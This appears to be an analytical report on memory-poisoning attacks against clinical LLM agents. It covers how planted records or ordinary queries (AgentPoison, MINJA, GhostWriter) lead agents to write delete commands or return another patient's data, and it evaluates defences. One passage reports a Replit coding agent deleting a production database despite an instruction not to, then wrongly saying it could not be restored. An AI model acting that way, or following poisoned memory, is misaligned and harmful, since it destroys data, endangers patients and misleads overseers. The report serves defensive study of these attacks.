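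Chen and colleagues report using 100 test questions, but 65.6 and 68.9 percent cannot be shares of 100 single tests. Both match whole numbers out of 61 (40 and 42), as do the accuracy figures for LLaMA 3, so some questions may have been dropped. With 61 tests, the margin of error on 65.6 percent is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the differences between the four outcome rates may be mostly chance.

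### From a stated intention to a lost record

"The agent deleted a patient's data" could describe four different events, and each needs its own evidence.

| Event | Evidence that it happened | Measured in the experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states that it will delete data | Its written reasoning | Yes, as action success |
| The agent writes a delete command | Its program | Yes, as outcome success |
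| The database carries out the command | Missing rows or a database log | No |
| The data is permanently lost | Failed attempts to recover it | No |

The chance of permanent loss is a product of three probabilities:

P(loss) = P(command) × P(the command runs, given that the agent writes it) × P(recovery fails, given that it runs)

The 58.3 percent in the first row of results estimates P(command) when the trigger is in the question. The other two terms depend on the hospital's systems. If the agent's account has no permission to delete anything, the second term is zero, so the product is also zero.

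Chen and colleagues define the outcome as a SQL command called DeleteDB. SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases, has no such command. It removes rows with DELETE and tables with DROP. The name looks more like the Python functions that EHRAgent calls, such as LoadDB and FilterDB, but none of the six tools that Shi and colleagues list deletes anything. Python would stop at the call with an error unless Chen and colleagues had added a DeleteDB function, and they don't describe one. They also don't report that the command ran or that any data went missing.

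EHRAgent could still delete records even though DeleteDB is an invalid command and the agent has no delete tool. One of its six tools runs whatever SQL the model writes, so in trying to fix the error, the model could replace DeleteDB with a command that works. The program also runs in the agent's local environment, so it can do anything that the account running it can do.

The definition also doesn't specify how much data would be deleted. An intention to delete one patient's data counts as the target action, but the name DeleteDB suggests deleting an entire database. A hospital would treat those as very different incidents, but both count equally toward the outcome rate.

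### When the stated intention and the code disagree

GPT-3.5 often stated an intention to delete but did not write the delete command. In 96.8 percent of all tests with the contrastive retriever, the agent retrieved only poisoned records and stated this intention, but it wrote the command in only 58.3 percent. In at least 38.5 percent of the tests, therefore, it stated the intention without writing the command.

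With the same retriever, LLaMA 3 showed the reverse pattern, as its output included the stated intention in 21.5 percent of tests and the delete command in 65.6 percent. At least two-thirds of its delete commands therefore came without the statement Chen and colleagues were looking for, so a hospital that monitored only the agent's reasoning would have missed most of them.

LLaMA 3 may have written the delete command without first stating an intention to delete, or it may have stated the intention in words that the researchers did not count. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they identified either the intention or the command, for example whether they searched for an exact phrase. They also do not say which version of the code counts when EHRAgent revises it several times. If a delete command in any draft is enough, the attack would count as successful even if the agent later removed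 the command.

No test used the trigger in the question with only clean records in memory, so the results don't directly show that the poisoned records caused the delete commands. Comparisons with other attacks give partial evidence that they did, because the agent wrote far more delete commands when it retrieved poisoned records more often. With LLaMA 3 and the end-to-end retriever, four other methods achieved full poisoned retrieval in only 6 to 15 percent of tests, and the agent wrote a delete command in 8 to 20 percent. With AgentPoison, these rates were 96.7 and 68.9 percent.

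With the contrastive retriever, BadChain's wording retrieved only poisoned records in 31.1 percent of LLaMA 3's tests, yet the outcome rate was 65.6 percent, the same as AgentPoison's with perfect retrieval. One poisoned record retrieved alongside a good one may have been enough to produce the command.

Comparison with AutoDAN, a method for writing fluent text that gets round a model's safety training, helps separate the effect of memory from the effect of the question. For EHRAgent, AutoDAN's wording was itself a request to delete. With that request in the question and poisoned records usually in the prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote the deletion command in only 27.4 percent of tests. AgentPoison's wording did not mention deletion, yet the rate was more than twice as high, so a request in the question does not explain AgentPoison's result with GPT-3.5.

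The attack also still worked after small changes to the trigger. When Chen and colleagues inserted letters or a word into it, or paraphrased it, the outcome rate for GPT-3.5 stayed between 50.0 and 57.2 percent. Rephrasing the clinician's whole question had a much larger effect, which a later section covers.

### Hiding a record and erasing it

The effect of a delete command in a working hospital depends first on the software that receives it. Many record systems exchange data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that represents clinical information as linked records of fixed types, such as a patient, a laboratory result or a medication order. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of tests for clinical agents, lists Epic, Cerner and Oracle Health among the vendors that support FHIR. A program reads a FHIR record with a GET request, creates one with POST, replaces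 one with PUT and removes one with DELETE.

The FHIR standard doesn't require servers to accept deletions. A server may reject them for a whole type of record, or reject the deletion of a particular record because other records refer to it. Once a record is deleted, it no longer appears in searches, and an ordinary attempt to read it fails. But the server may keep the earlier versions, and a later update can bring the record back. In HAPI FHIR, a widely used open-source server, an ordinary delete leaves the earlier versions in the database, and a separate operation called expunge erases them.

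Deletion is usually the wrong way to correct a mistake in a clinical record. If a nurse enters a drug for the wrong patient, staff usually mark the entry "entered in error". It stays in the system so that staff can later see what a doctor was looking at when making a decision.

Keeping such entries can mislead agents. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), which tests agents on questions about patients' charts, points out that an agent can find the right record but misread its lifecycle state, the field that shows whether an entry is active, completed or invalid. An agent that ignored this field could report a drug that the patient never received.

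Hiding a record can also harm the patient. If an agent wrongly marks a penicillin allergy as an error, the next doctor may not see it in the normal view. The hospital can restore the entry in seconds, but it may not notice the mistake until the patient has a bad reaction.

An audit log, which lists who read or changed each record and when, helps people notice a deletion but does not prevent it. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a proposed design for software that summarises patient records, recommends combining audit logging with least privilege, which means giving each account only the rights its task requires. If a memory-based agent deleted data, an ordinary log would show when its account did so, but not which past case was in the prompt. Unless the agent also logged what it had retrieved, investigators could not tell whether a poisoned memory record or a simple coding error caused the deletion.

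Hospitals also have legal duties. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires organisations that hold electronic health information to record activity in their systems and keep retrievable exact copies of the information. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must keep medical records for at least five years, and state law can require longer. The backup requirement makes permanent loss less likely, but none of these rules stops a deletion command from running. Because of the retention requirements, permanently deleting a record may break the law as well as harm the patient.

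Many of these protections are part of the record software, so an agent that runs SQL directly on the database tables may bypass them. For example, a FHIR server's code saves the old version of a record when it handles a request, but that code doesn't run if a program deletes the row directly from the database. EHRAgent queries tables directly, so its commands could bypass these protections in a live installation.

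### One request under three kinds of access

Suppose a clinician asks whether patient 1042 has received aspirin. The agent retrieves a poisoned record from its memory and writes a SQL command to delete all of that patient's prescriptions.

If EHRAgent has read-only access, the database rejects the delete command and returns an error. EHRAgent then looks for the cause of the error and may try other versions of the command, which the database also rejects. The clinician gets no answer or a wrong one, but the prescriptions remain in the database. The repeated rejections are a useful warning, because an agent that only answers questions has no reason to attempt a deletion. Read-only access does not stop the agent from showing the clinician another patient's data, which the next section covers.

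An ordinary clinical user's access varies between hospitals. An agent working through the record software might have the clinician's own rights, which include ordering drugs and correcting entries but not erasing them. The software cannot accept the SQL command, but the agent could still imitate the deletion in the poisoned record by marking each prescription as entered in error, which its rights allow. The prescriptions would disappear from the normal view, while the earlier versions and the audit log would remain. Staff could reverse the change, though a nurse might miss a dose in the meantime.

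If the agent has administrator access to the database, the command deletes the prescriptions from the live tables. The record software may keep no earlier version because the deletion bypassed it. Recovery then depends on backups. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at 3 p.m., the backup lacks 13 hours of new prescriptions. A transaction log, which records every change to the database, may fill that gap if the agent's account could not delete the log too.

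Even a good backup is awkward to use. Restoring the entire database to its 2 a.m. state would erase 13 hours of entries for every other patient, so staff would have to restore a separate copy, find the missing rows and put them back. This is harder when one patient's care is recorded across many tables linked by identifiers, as in MIMIC-III. Depending on its settings, a database may block the deletion of a row that other rows refer to, delete the linked rows too, or leave them referring to a row that no longer exists.

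The same retrieved record and command can therefore lead to a refused request, a reversible correction or a long recovery job. By Chen and colleagues' definition, the memory attack is equally successful in all three cases. A later section covers how to restrict an agent's permissions without making it useless.

### A production database deleted by a coding agent

The best-known deletion by an LLM agent happened outside medicine. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission.

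The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

In this case the database carried out the delete command, which did not happen in the AgentPoison experiment, but the loss was not permanent. The deletion involved no attacker and no trigger. The agent had access to live data during development work, and the only safeguard against deletion was an instruction in ordinary language. Masad's remedy was therefore to change what the agent could access.

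Neither Lemkin nor Masad attributed the deletion to a retrieved record of a past case. The incident is therefore evidence about permissions rather than memory. It also shows that an agent's account of the damage can be wrong, so a hospital should check the database itself before deciding what it has lost.

### Benchmarks in which agents can change records

A benchmark for clinical agents could in principle measure whether a harmful command takes effect, which AgentPoison did not do, but many benchmarks don't let agents change records. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests whether agents can answer questions about single patients. Each question requires an average of 14.5 FHIR records, and the hardest require more than 2,000. The agents in *PatientFlowSynth* also have read-only access.

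MedAgentBench is the main benchmark in which agents also place orders. It has 300 physician-written tasks and a FHIR server with data on about 100 patients. Five of its ten task families can involve a change, such as recording a measurement or requesting a referral (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, *Same Patient, Different Order*, 2026). According to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), only three of the 300 tasks call for a medication order, so the study added 15 tasks on magnesium and potassium replacement to examine errors in these orders.

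An agent in MedAgentBench can send GET and POST requests but not DELETE, so it cannot request a deletion. Its POST requests don't change the server's data either. The benchmark checks that each request is in a readable format and tells the agent that it succeeded, but never passes it to the server. The designers chose this because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, so resetting it after every task would be slow. Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed the effect in 1,000 runs. Their agents issued 189 requests for services such as tests and referrals, and the server contained none of them afterwards.

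This shortcut can hide failed orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent some of the agents' orders to the real server and found that it rejected those addressed to one destination, although the benchmark had returned a success message to the agents for these orders. A deletion test with the same design would count a command as successful even if a working server would have rejected it.

Other benchmarks come closer to a working system. *PhysicianBench* runs a HAPI FHIR server with a persistent database. Its agents can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients, but none of the listed tools can delete FHIR records. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives its agents nine tools for reading records and three that simulate changes, mainly ordering or flagging. Bellibatlu and colleagues also mention a test environment by Mokssit and colleagues (2026) that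 carries out agents' changes on a server and can then reset it, which a safe experiment on deletion would need.

These benchmarks focus on creating records, which makes sense for measuring clinical usefulness because doctors place orders far more often than they delete anything. Good scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles destructive commands. An agent that can only create records can still do serious harm if a bad past case in its memory leads it to order the wrong dose.

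The second version of MedAgentBench keeps the environment but adds memory to the agent, among other changes. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports that memory raised GPT-4.1's success rate on this version from 91.0 to 98.0 percent. That gain gives developers a good reason to add memory of past cases to agents that can place orders. Nobody had poisoned the memory, so the result does not show how the same agent would respond to a harmful record in its memory.

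Anyone who runs that test should repeat each question several times. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models five times on each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks, with identical inputs. With Llama 3.1 8B set to allow some randomness in its output, the agent placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not others. In 28, the runs differed in a dose, a recorded value or the item ordered.

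The models were weak, passing between 18 and 31 percent of their runs, and their results varied much less at a nearly deterministic setting. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply to other models. But the variation affects how to interpret a safety test's results. If a poisoned record leads an agent to write a delete command in one run out of five, a single run has an 80 percent chance of missing it.

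## Returning another patient's data

An agent with read-only access can't delete a health record, but it can still read the wrong one. Suppose a clinician asks EHRAgent which drugs patient 1042 takes. The agent retrieves a stored case whose reasoning includes the false claim that patient 1042's data is stored under patient 1043's identifier. The agent follows this example, searches the prescriptions table for patient 1043, and returns that patient's actual drugs and dates.

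None of this raises an error, because the question is valid, the agent's account has permission to read the table, and the program runs. The hospital's database remains correct. The only mistake is in the agent's memory, which falsely links two identifiers.

The answer can harm both patients. A doctor might give patient 1042 a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes but the list doesn't show. The answer also reveals patient 1043's prescriptions to someone who may have no right to see them. If the doctor copies the list into patient 1042's chart, other staff may rely on it.

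### How the harm differs from deletion

| | Deleted record | Another patient's data |
|---|---|---|
| What remains in the system | Missing data and usually a log entry for the deletion | Unchanged data and a log entry for an ordinary read |
| What staff can reverse | The deletion, if a backup or earlier version exists | The false memory record, but not the disclosure or any treatment already given |
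| What the clinician sees | A gap or an empty result | A complete answer that may look plausible |

An audit log would show that the agent read patient 1043's prescriptions, which is normal for an agent that reads many patients' data every day. An investigator would also need the clinician's original question to see that it contained a different patient identifier.

Fixing the cause is easier than reversing a deletion, since staff only have to remove the false memory record and any copies of it. But the hospital would also have to find everyone who asked about patient 1042 before the record was removed and check what they did with the answers.

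It is less clear whether a clinician would notice missing data or another patient's data first. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. By that reasoning, a single deleted allergy could be easier to miss than a wrong one. However, an empty prescription list is easy to spot if the patient has been in hospital for a week. Another patient's list is easy to spot if it shows blood pressure tablets for a newborn, but not if both patients are elderly and have heart disease.

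### How often people notice the wrong patient

Wrong-patient errors occurred in hospitals long before LLM agents. ECRI, a non-profit that studies healthcare safety, analysed 7,613 such events at 181 healthcare organisations between January 2013 and August 2015. Its article in ICU Management & Practice (2016) links two of them to deaths. In one, a team did not resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest because it had opened another patient's record and followed the do-not-resuscitate order in it. In the other, a patient with an abnormal heart tracing had surgery based on a cardiac clearance meant for someone else.

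These two cases resemble the agent's error more closely than most wrong-patient events do, because the staff were treating the right person but using the wrong information.

Most of the reported errors did no harm. Of the 1,752 events with a harm score, staff caught 1,601 (91.4 percent) in time. This percentage doesn't measure how likely staff are to notice an error, because unnoticed mix-ups can't be reported. ECRI (2016) adds that organisations submitted the reports voluntarily, and that the reports probably represent a fraction of the mix-ups that occurred.

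Automated counts of wrong-patient orders have a similar gap. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches audit logs for orders that a clinician cancels and soon places again for a different patient. In one large health system, it found 11,537 wrong-patient orders among 21.4 million in 2018, or about one in 1,850. The method finds only errors that clinicians corrected themselves. It would also miss most harm from a wrong-patient answer, because the doctor would place the order for the intended patient but base it on another patient's data.

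Experiments with X-rays give a more direct estimate of how often people notice another patient's data. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) summarises three studies in which researchers deliberately mixed up patients' images. Readers detected 12.5, 0 and 31 percent of the mix-ups from the X-rays alone, and 64, 94.4 and 77 percent when a photograph of the patient accompanied each X-ray.

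In one real case, a wrong-patient error went unnoticed for six days. A radiologist interpreted an abdominal X-ray without looking at the attached photograph, which showed a different woman. Another doctor noticed the error when the next X-ray came with a photograph of the right patient. Tridandapani and colleagues found two wrong-patient errors in roughly the first 8,000 examinations with photographs, or one in 4,000. An earlier study at a large academic institution had found one in about 25,000 without photographs. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that many errors had previously gone unnoticed.

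*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (2020), a study of about 2.6 million orders, found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes new US recommendations that include such photographs, barcodes on wristbands, and identifying details on every part of the record's display.

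These measures help staff notice that they have opened the wrong chart. They offer little protection against a false link in an agent's memory, because the clinician has opened the right chart and named the right patient. The photograph and name at the top of the screen would be correct, but the drug list below would be another patient's.

Research on AI-written drafts gives another reason not to rely on the reader to catch errors. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 draft replies to patients' messages, including four with errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. A summary by epocrates reports that physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an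 error.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* cites a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But clinicians who check a note of their own consultation already know what happened, whereas they usually ask an agent for a drug list because they don't know the answer.

### An attack through ordinary questions

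AgentPoison requires write access to the agent's memory and a trigger in the victim's question. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested an attack, MINJA, that needs neither in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). The attacker is an ordinary user who submits questions and sees the answers. Those questions lead the agent to write a false association into its reasoning, and the agent then saves the case to memory. If another user later asks an innocent question about the same patient, the agent may retrieve the case and repeat the association.

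The patient's identifier serves as the trigger, so the attack needs no special phrase. Any genuine question about the patient has to include the identifier. An attacker therefore has to choose a victim in advance but doesn't have to influence what the clinician types.

Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, model and dataset, each with nine pairs of victim and target. On average, 98.2 percent of the attacker's questions produced the intended false reasoning (the injection success rate), as did 76.8 percent of later test questions about the victim (the attack success rate). These averages are not specific to health records, because the agents also included a shopping assistant and a system that answers multiple-choice questions.

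The two tests of EHRAgent, both with GPT-4, gave quite different results:

| Dataset | What the attack replaced | Injection success | Attack success | Range of attack success across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One patient's identifier with another's | 95.6% | 57.0% | 43.3–76.7% |
| eICU | One medication with another | 98.5% | 90.0% | 86.7–96.7% |

Only the MIMIC-III test measured wrong-patient retrieval. The 90 percent result for eICU is evidence of a different danger, in which a clinician asks about one drug and the agent reasons about another.

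The attack success rate counts answers that contain the false reasoning, whether or not the agent would otherwise have answered correctly. It does not measure the share of clinicians who received another patient's data. The deletion experiment showed that an agent's code may not match its stated reasoning, and even a program that searches for the wrong patient can fail for other reasons.

EHRAgent saved every completed case in these tests, because users could not easily judge whether an answer was right. This made injection easier than in a system that saves only verified answers. The shopping agent saved only cases that had gone as its user wanted, but this does not protect the memory when the user is the attacker, and injection still succeeded at least 96 percent of the time.

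The attacker also supplied at least a fifth of EHRAgent's memory. The memory began with four correct records, then ordinary users added 50 questions about other patients and the attacker added 15. By comparison, Chen and colleagues planted 0.29 percent of the memory for AgentPoison. Accuracy on questions about other patients changed by less than one percentage point on average, so most users would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

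### What sharing a memory adds

MINJA depends on a shared memory. If each clinician's agent kept a separate store, an attacker with an ordinary account could corrupt only their own answers. Dong and colleagues argue that sharing is common because agents need many varied examples. One of their weaker illustrations is ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which they cite as a way for users to share saved memories. That setting lets OpenAI train its models on conversations, which is different from placing one user's memories in another user's prompt.

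Hospital staff have good reason to share one memory store. A program that finds one patient's last prescription is useful to any colleague who asks a similar question. If each user had a separate store, a newly hired doctor's agent would have almost no examples.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues in which agents revealed one user's information to another because they searched a pooled memory. In MemLeak's tests with synthetic users, separating the memory stores, filtering records by owner, and checking who owned the retrieved text each blocked this kind of leak.

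In a hospital, it matters whether the system filters records by user or by patient. Filtering by user would keep an attacker's record away from other clinicians, but filtering by patient would not, because the poisoned record and the clinician's question are both about patient 1042. Filtering by user would also fail if the attacker had taken over the clinician's account, a possibility that Dong and colleagues raise.

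Labelling each record with its source does not reliably stop an agent from using another person's data if the agent still chooses which records to use. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents whose shared memory named the user behind each preference, with instructions to treat the current user's own preferences as authoritative. The agents still made mistakes, even though nobody had attacked the memory. When ordering a drink for a user whose memory specified extra ice, one agent applied the preference of another user who had ordered the same drink hot.

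### How correct records compete with a false one

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested MINJA against a health-record agent under conditions less favourable to the attacker. They chose one pair of patients and wrote 50 versions of the attack, each meant to make questions about the first patient return the second patient's data. The agent searched its memory by edit distance, as the original EHRAgent did.

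In the first condition, the memory was empty before the attack. In the second, it held six correct records, four general health questions and two about the victim. Sunil and colleagues then raised the number of attack queries from two to four, which made little difference, and varied how many records the agent retrieved.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved (maximum) | GPT-4o-mini: injection success | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: injection success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
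|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 52.94% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 26.67% | 6.67% | 99.95% | 0% |
| Six correct records, four attack queries | 3 | 26% | 6% | 99% | 0% |
| Six correct records, four attack queries | 5 | 50% | 20% | 93.94% | 13.33% |
| Six correct records, four attack queries | 10 | 100% | 38% | 97.87% | 27.27% |

An invented example shows why the correct records helped. Suppose a clinician asks about patient 1042, and the memory contains ten records at these edit distances from the question:

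- Correct records about patient 1042: 8 and 12
- Other correct records: 15, 31, 34 and 40
- Poisoned records: 18, 22, 26 and 29

If the agent retrieves three records, it gets the correct ones at distances 8, 12 and 15. If it retrieves five, it also gets the poisoned records at 18 and 22. If it retrieves ten, all four poisoned records enter the prompt. Without the six correct records, even the three nearest would all be poisoned. In this example, the correct records protect the agent by taking up places in the prompt, and retrieving more records weakens that protection.

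In the experiment by Sunil and colleagues, the memory started with six records, and the four attack queries would bring it to ten. Unless the memory also carried over records from other runs, an agent that retrieved ten records was retrieving the entire memory.

Correct records can also help by showing the model the right pattern even when a poisoned record is in the prompt. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62 percent of tests when the memory held only poisoned records, but in 38 percent when the agent retrieved ten records, most of them presumably correct.

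The injection rates give a further clue. Sunil and colleagues do not define injection precisely, but for GPT-4o-mini they relate it to whether the poisoned material reaches the prompt. On that reading, the chance that the attack succeeds once the material is there is

- five records: 20 / 50 = 40 percent
- ten records: 38 / 100 = 38 percent

The two figures are almost the same, so there is no sign that the model became easier to mislead. This suggests that overall success was higher with ten records because poisoned records reached the prompt more often.

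Llama-3.1-8B does not fit this explanation. Its injection rate stayed above 93 percent, while attack success rose from 0 to 27.27 percent. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the model stored the false statements in memory but followed the correct examples when it answered. So a high injection rate does not necessarily mean a later user is in danger.

### The limits of the test

The main weakness is that only one pair of patients was tested. In the MIMIC-III tests by Dong and colleagues, attack success varied by more than 30 percentage points between pairs, so another pair might have given a noticeably different result. Testing fifty versions of an attack on one patient shows how much the wording affects the result, but can't show whether the attack would work as well on other patients.

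The two correct records about the victim also have problems. The patient's identifier is in the eICU format, but the stored programs search tables from MIMIC-III. One program, as printed, has a placeholder where the code for a laboratory test should be, so it could not have found the result. These records may still have protected the agent, since they showed the agent using the identifier from the question, but they are poor examples of the successful cases a hospital would want to store.

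The empty and populated memory conditions may also have differed by more than six records. For Llama, Sunil and colleagues say they cleared the memory between attacks in the empty condition but let queries accumulate in the populated one, so some of the protection could have come from the accumulated queries. Several of the percentages cannot be shares of 50 tests, so the number of usable results evidently varied too.

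Both models are small and date from 2024. A stronger model might recognise a false association more often, but it might also follow an example more reliably. On the shopping task, MINJA succeeded in 77.4 percent of tests with GPT-4 and 98.9 percent with the newer GPT-4o. The attacks on GPT-5.5 described earlier are another reason not to assume that newer models are immune, though they did not involve health records.

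### Would millions of records keep the agent safe?

A hospital's database may contain millions of prescriptions and test results, but the agent's memory grows only when somebody asks a question and the agent saves the case. At 1,000 saved questions a day, the memory would take nearly three years to reach a million cases. Sunil and colleagues confuse the database with the memory when they infer that the attack would be much harder in practice because healthcare systems easily contain millions of records.

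Even a million records would not protect the agent by number alone. The agent retrieves a poisoned record whenever fewer than K correct records are closer to the question, where K is the number it retrieves. If N is the number of correct records and p is the chance that any one of them is closer than the poisoned record, then

expected number of closer records = N × p

Let p be the probability that a correct record is closer to the question than the poisoned one. With a million correct records that vary independently and K = 4, if p is one in a million, the expected number of closer records is 1, and the agent retrieves the poisoned record about 98 percent of the time. If p is one in 100,000, the expected number is 10, and the chance falls to about 1 percent. The chance depends on how many correct records closely resemble the question, and an attacker who guesses the clinician's wording can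 make p very small.

Dong and colleagues found that the effect of ordinary questions on the attack depends on the data. When they increased the number of these questions from 25 to 100 and kept the attack the same, its success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6 to 88.9 percent on eICU. Their explanation is that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from one patient to another, so ordinary questions compete more strongly with the poisoned ones.

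None of those ordinary questions concerned the victim, so records about other patients can protect the agent if people ask about them in similar words. This partly supports Sunil and colleagues' inference, since a busy hospital would accumulate many nearly identical questions. It also means a memory full of varied questions could offer much less protection than its size suggests.

Records about the same patient are also likely to be close to the question because they share its identifier. They show the agent using patient 1042's own data, which directly contradicts the false association. But the agent has such records only if somebody has already asked about that patient. A new emergency patient may have none, even if the memory contains many cases about other people.

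A realistic test would vary the number of questions in memory about the victim separately from the number about other patients. One set of runs would add thousands of questions about other patients and none about the victim, and another would increase the number about the victim in a memory of fixed size. The test would also need many pairs of patients and a check on whether the final answer contained the wrong person's data. Neither study did this, so the drop from 62 to 6.67 percent shows that a few relevant records can help, but not how many a hospital would need.

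## Checking records before they are stored or used

An operator can check a record before the agent saves it or when the agent retrieves it for a new task, and can also compare it with the other records retrieved for that task. A check before storage can use the record's origin, but nobody yet knows which question will retrieve the record. The question is known at retrieval, though the origin may be lost by then. Comparing records adds evidence from other past cases, which helps only if enough of those cases are sound.

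### A trust score before storage

Sunil and colleagues, whose attack tests showed that a few correct records can crowd out false ones, also built a defence for the same kind of health-record agent. The defence gives each new record a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model assesses whether the record's program is safe, is relevant to the question and gives the correct answer. The system can also rerun the program in isolation and search for wording that redirects one patient's identifier to another's. Only records with high scores enter memory. Their scores then decline with age, and the agent ignores records that fall below a threshold.

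Sunil and colleagues tested the defence with 101 poisoned questions, using the same model as agent and guard in each run.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate records | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned records among those accepted | 0 | 54 |
| Average score of rejected records | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Score of accepted records | none accepted | 1.0 for every record |

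With GPT-4o-mini, the defence kept bad records out of memory by saving no records at all, so the agent also lost the benefit of memory. The storage check blocked only two of the 101 poisoned questions, probably because the guard had stopped many of the others earlier. The run therefore provides little evidence about whether the score can separate good records from bad ones.

With Gemini-2.0-Flash, about two-thirds of the accepted records were poisoned. A different threshold would not have helped, because no record scored between 0.4 and 1.0. The retrieval filter would also have kept all 82 accepted records. Lowering scores with age would eventually remove the poisoned records, but also correct records of the same age.

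The dataset also gave the guard the correct answers, which a hospital would not have. The guard still failed, possibly because a record can contain a correct answer to one question and a false statement that affects the answer to the next question.

### Confidence, plausibility and correctness

Suppose a record claims that the hospital has moved patient 1042's data to patient 1043's identifier. The claim is plausible because hospitals do merge duplicate charts, so a guard model may give it a high confidence score. But the claim is correct only if both identifiers belong to the same person, which the model cannot verify from the record alone. Sunil and colleagues conclude that their defence worked as a "confidence filter" rather than a "security filter".

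They propose checking such redirects against a database that the agent cannot change. In a hospital, this could be the master patient index, which links each person to their identifiers and records merged charts. An ordinary program could extract both identifiers from the record, look them up, and reject the record unless the index links them, however persuasively the record is worded.

The index can show whether two identifiers belong to the same person, but not whether the clinician may see that person's data or whether the stored program searches the right table. It also would not catch the version of MINJA that replaces one medication with another, which would need a separate check against the drug named in the question. Sunil and colleagues leave the idea to future work, so it has no measured success rate.

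### Checking where a record came from

A storage check can also depend on who supplied the information. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this on office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. Their attack, GhostWriter, sends the assistant a message containing false information to get it to save that information and act on it later. Across five memory designs and four models, the undefended assistants saved the planted content in about 98 percent of tests, and the content later changed their behaviour at an average rate of about 60 percent.

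Their proposed defence, AM-Sentry, has three storage policies of increasing strictness and an optional screen at retrieval. The loosest policy simply asks an LLM whether the information is worth saving. Under the middle policy, an LLM scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for origin (o), reliability (r), type (t) and usefulness (u). Fixed formulas then decide whether to save it:

usefulness score = 0.6u + 0.4r, which must exceed 0.4

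vulnerability score = t × (1 − o), which must be below 0.6

An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email gets a vulnerability score of 0.8 and the policy rejects it. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so a claim from the same sender that a colleague has a new email address scores 0.08. The policy accepts this claim if the LLM considers it essential, even if its reliability score is zero. Yet Torres and colleagues illustrate their attack with a false change of address.

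A statement that the LLM classifies as a fact has a type score of zero, so its vulnerability score is zero whatever its source. A false claim about where a patient's data is stored could therefore pass if the LLM classifies it as a fact. The middle policy still admitted at least 70 percent of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is consistent with this weakness.

Under the strictest policy, an LLM checks each record against a seven-point list, which includes whether the record could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A second LLM then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This policy admitted an average of 15 percent of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but 77 percent with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

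The retrieval screen can catch records that the storage policy missed. It drops those that are irrelevant to the query, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Combined with the strictest storage policy, it reduced the average attack success rate to below 12 percent with the three stronger models and to 20 percent with Llama. In the memory design that Torres and colleagues examine most closely, the defence had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers.

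These results are for attacks worded as polite statements, which were the hardest to detect. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it caught 85 percent of the attacks worded as commands but only 6 percent of the polite ones. DataFilter, a model trained to detect prompt injection, caught neither kind.

AM-Sentry would need changes before it could protect a driving or health-record agent. Its checklist penalises records that could change the agent's behaviour, but demonstrations are meant to change it. It also gives the user the highest trust score, even though the attacker in MINJA is a user. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and tested only attackers who did not know about the defence. An attacker who knew the scoring rules could word a message to score well.

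Origin labels are more reliable when software outside the agent assigns them. AM-Sentry's middle policy relies on an LLM to judge the origin, so a convincing imitation of an internal email may receive too high a score. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) describes attackers with write access who label forged records as the agent's own verified reasoning. A digital signature would make such forgery harder by showing which account created the record and whether anyone had changed it since. It would not show that the record was true, or that the person using the account was its owner.

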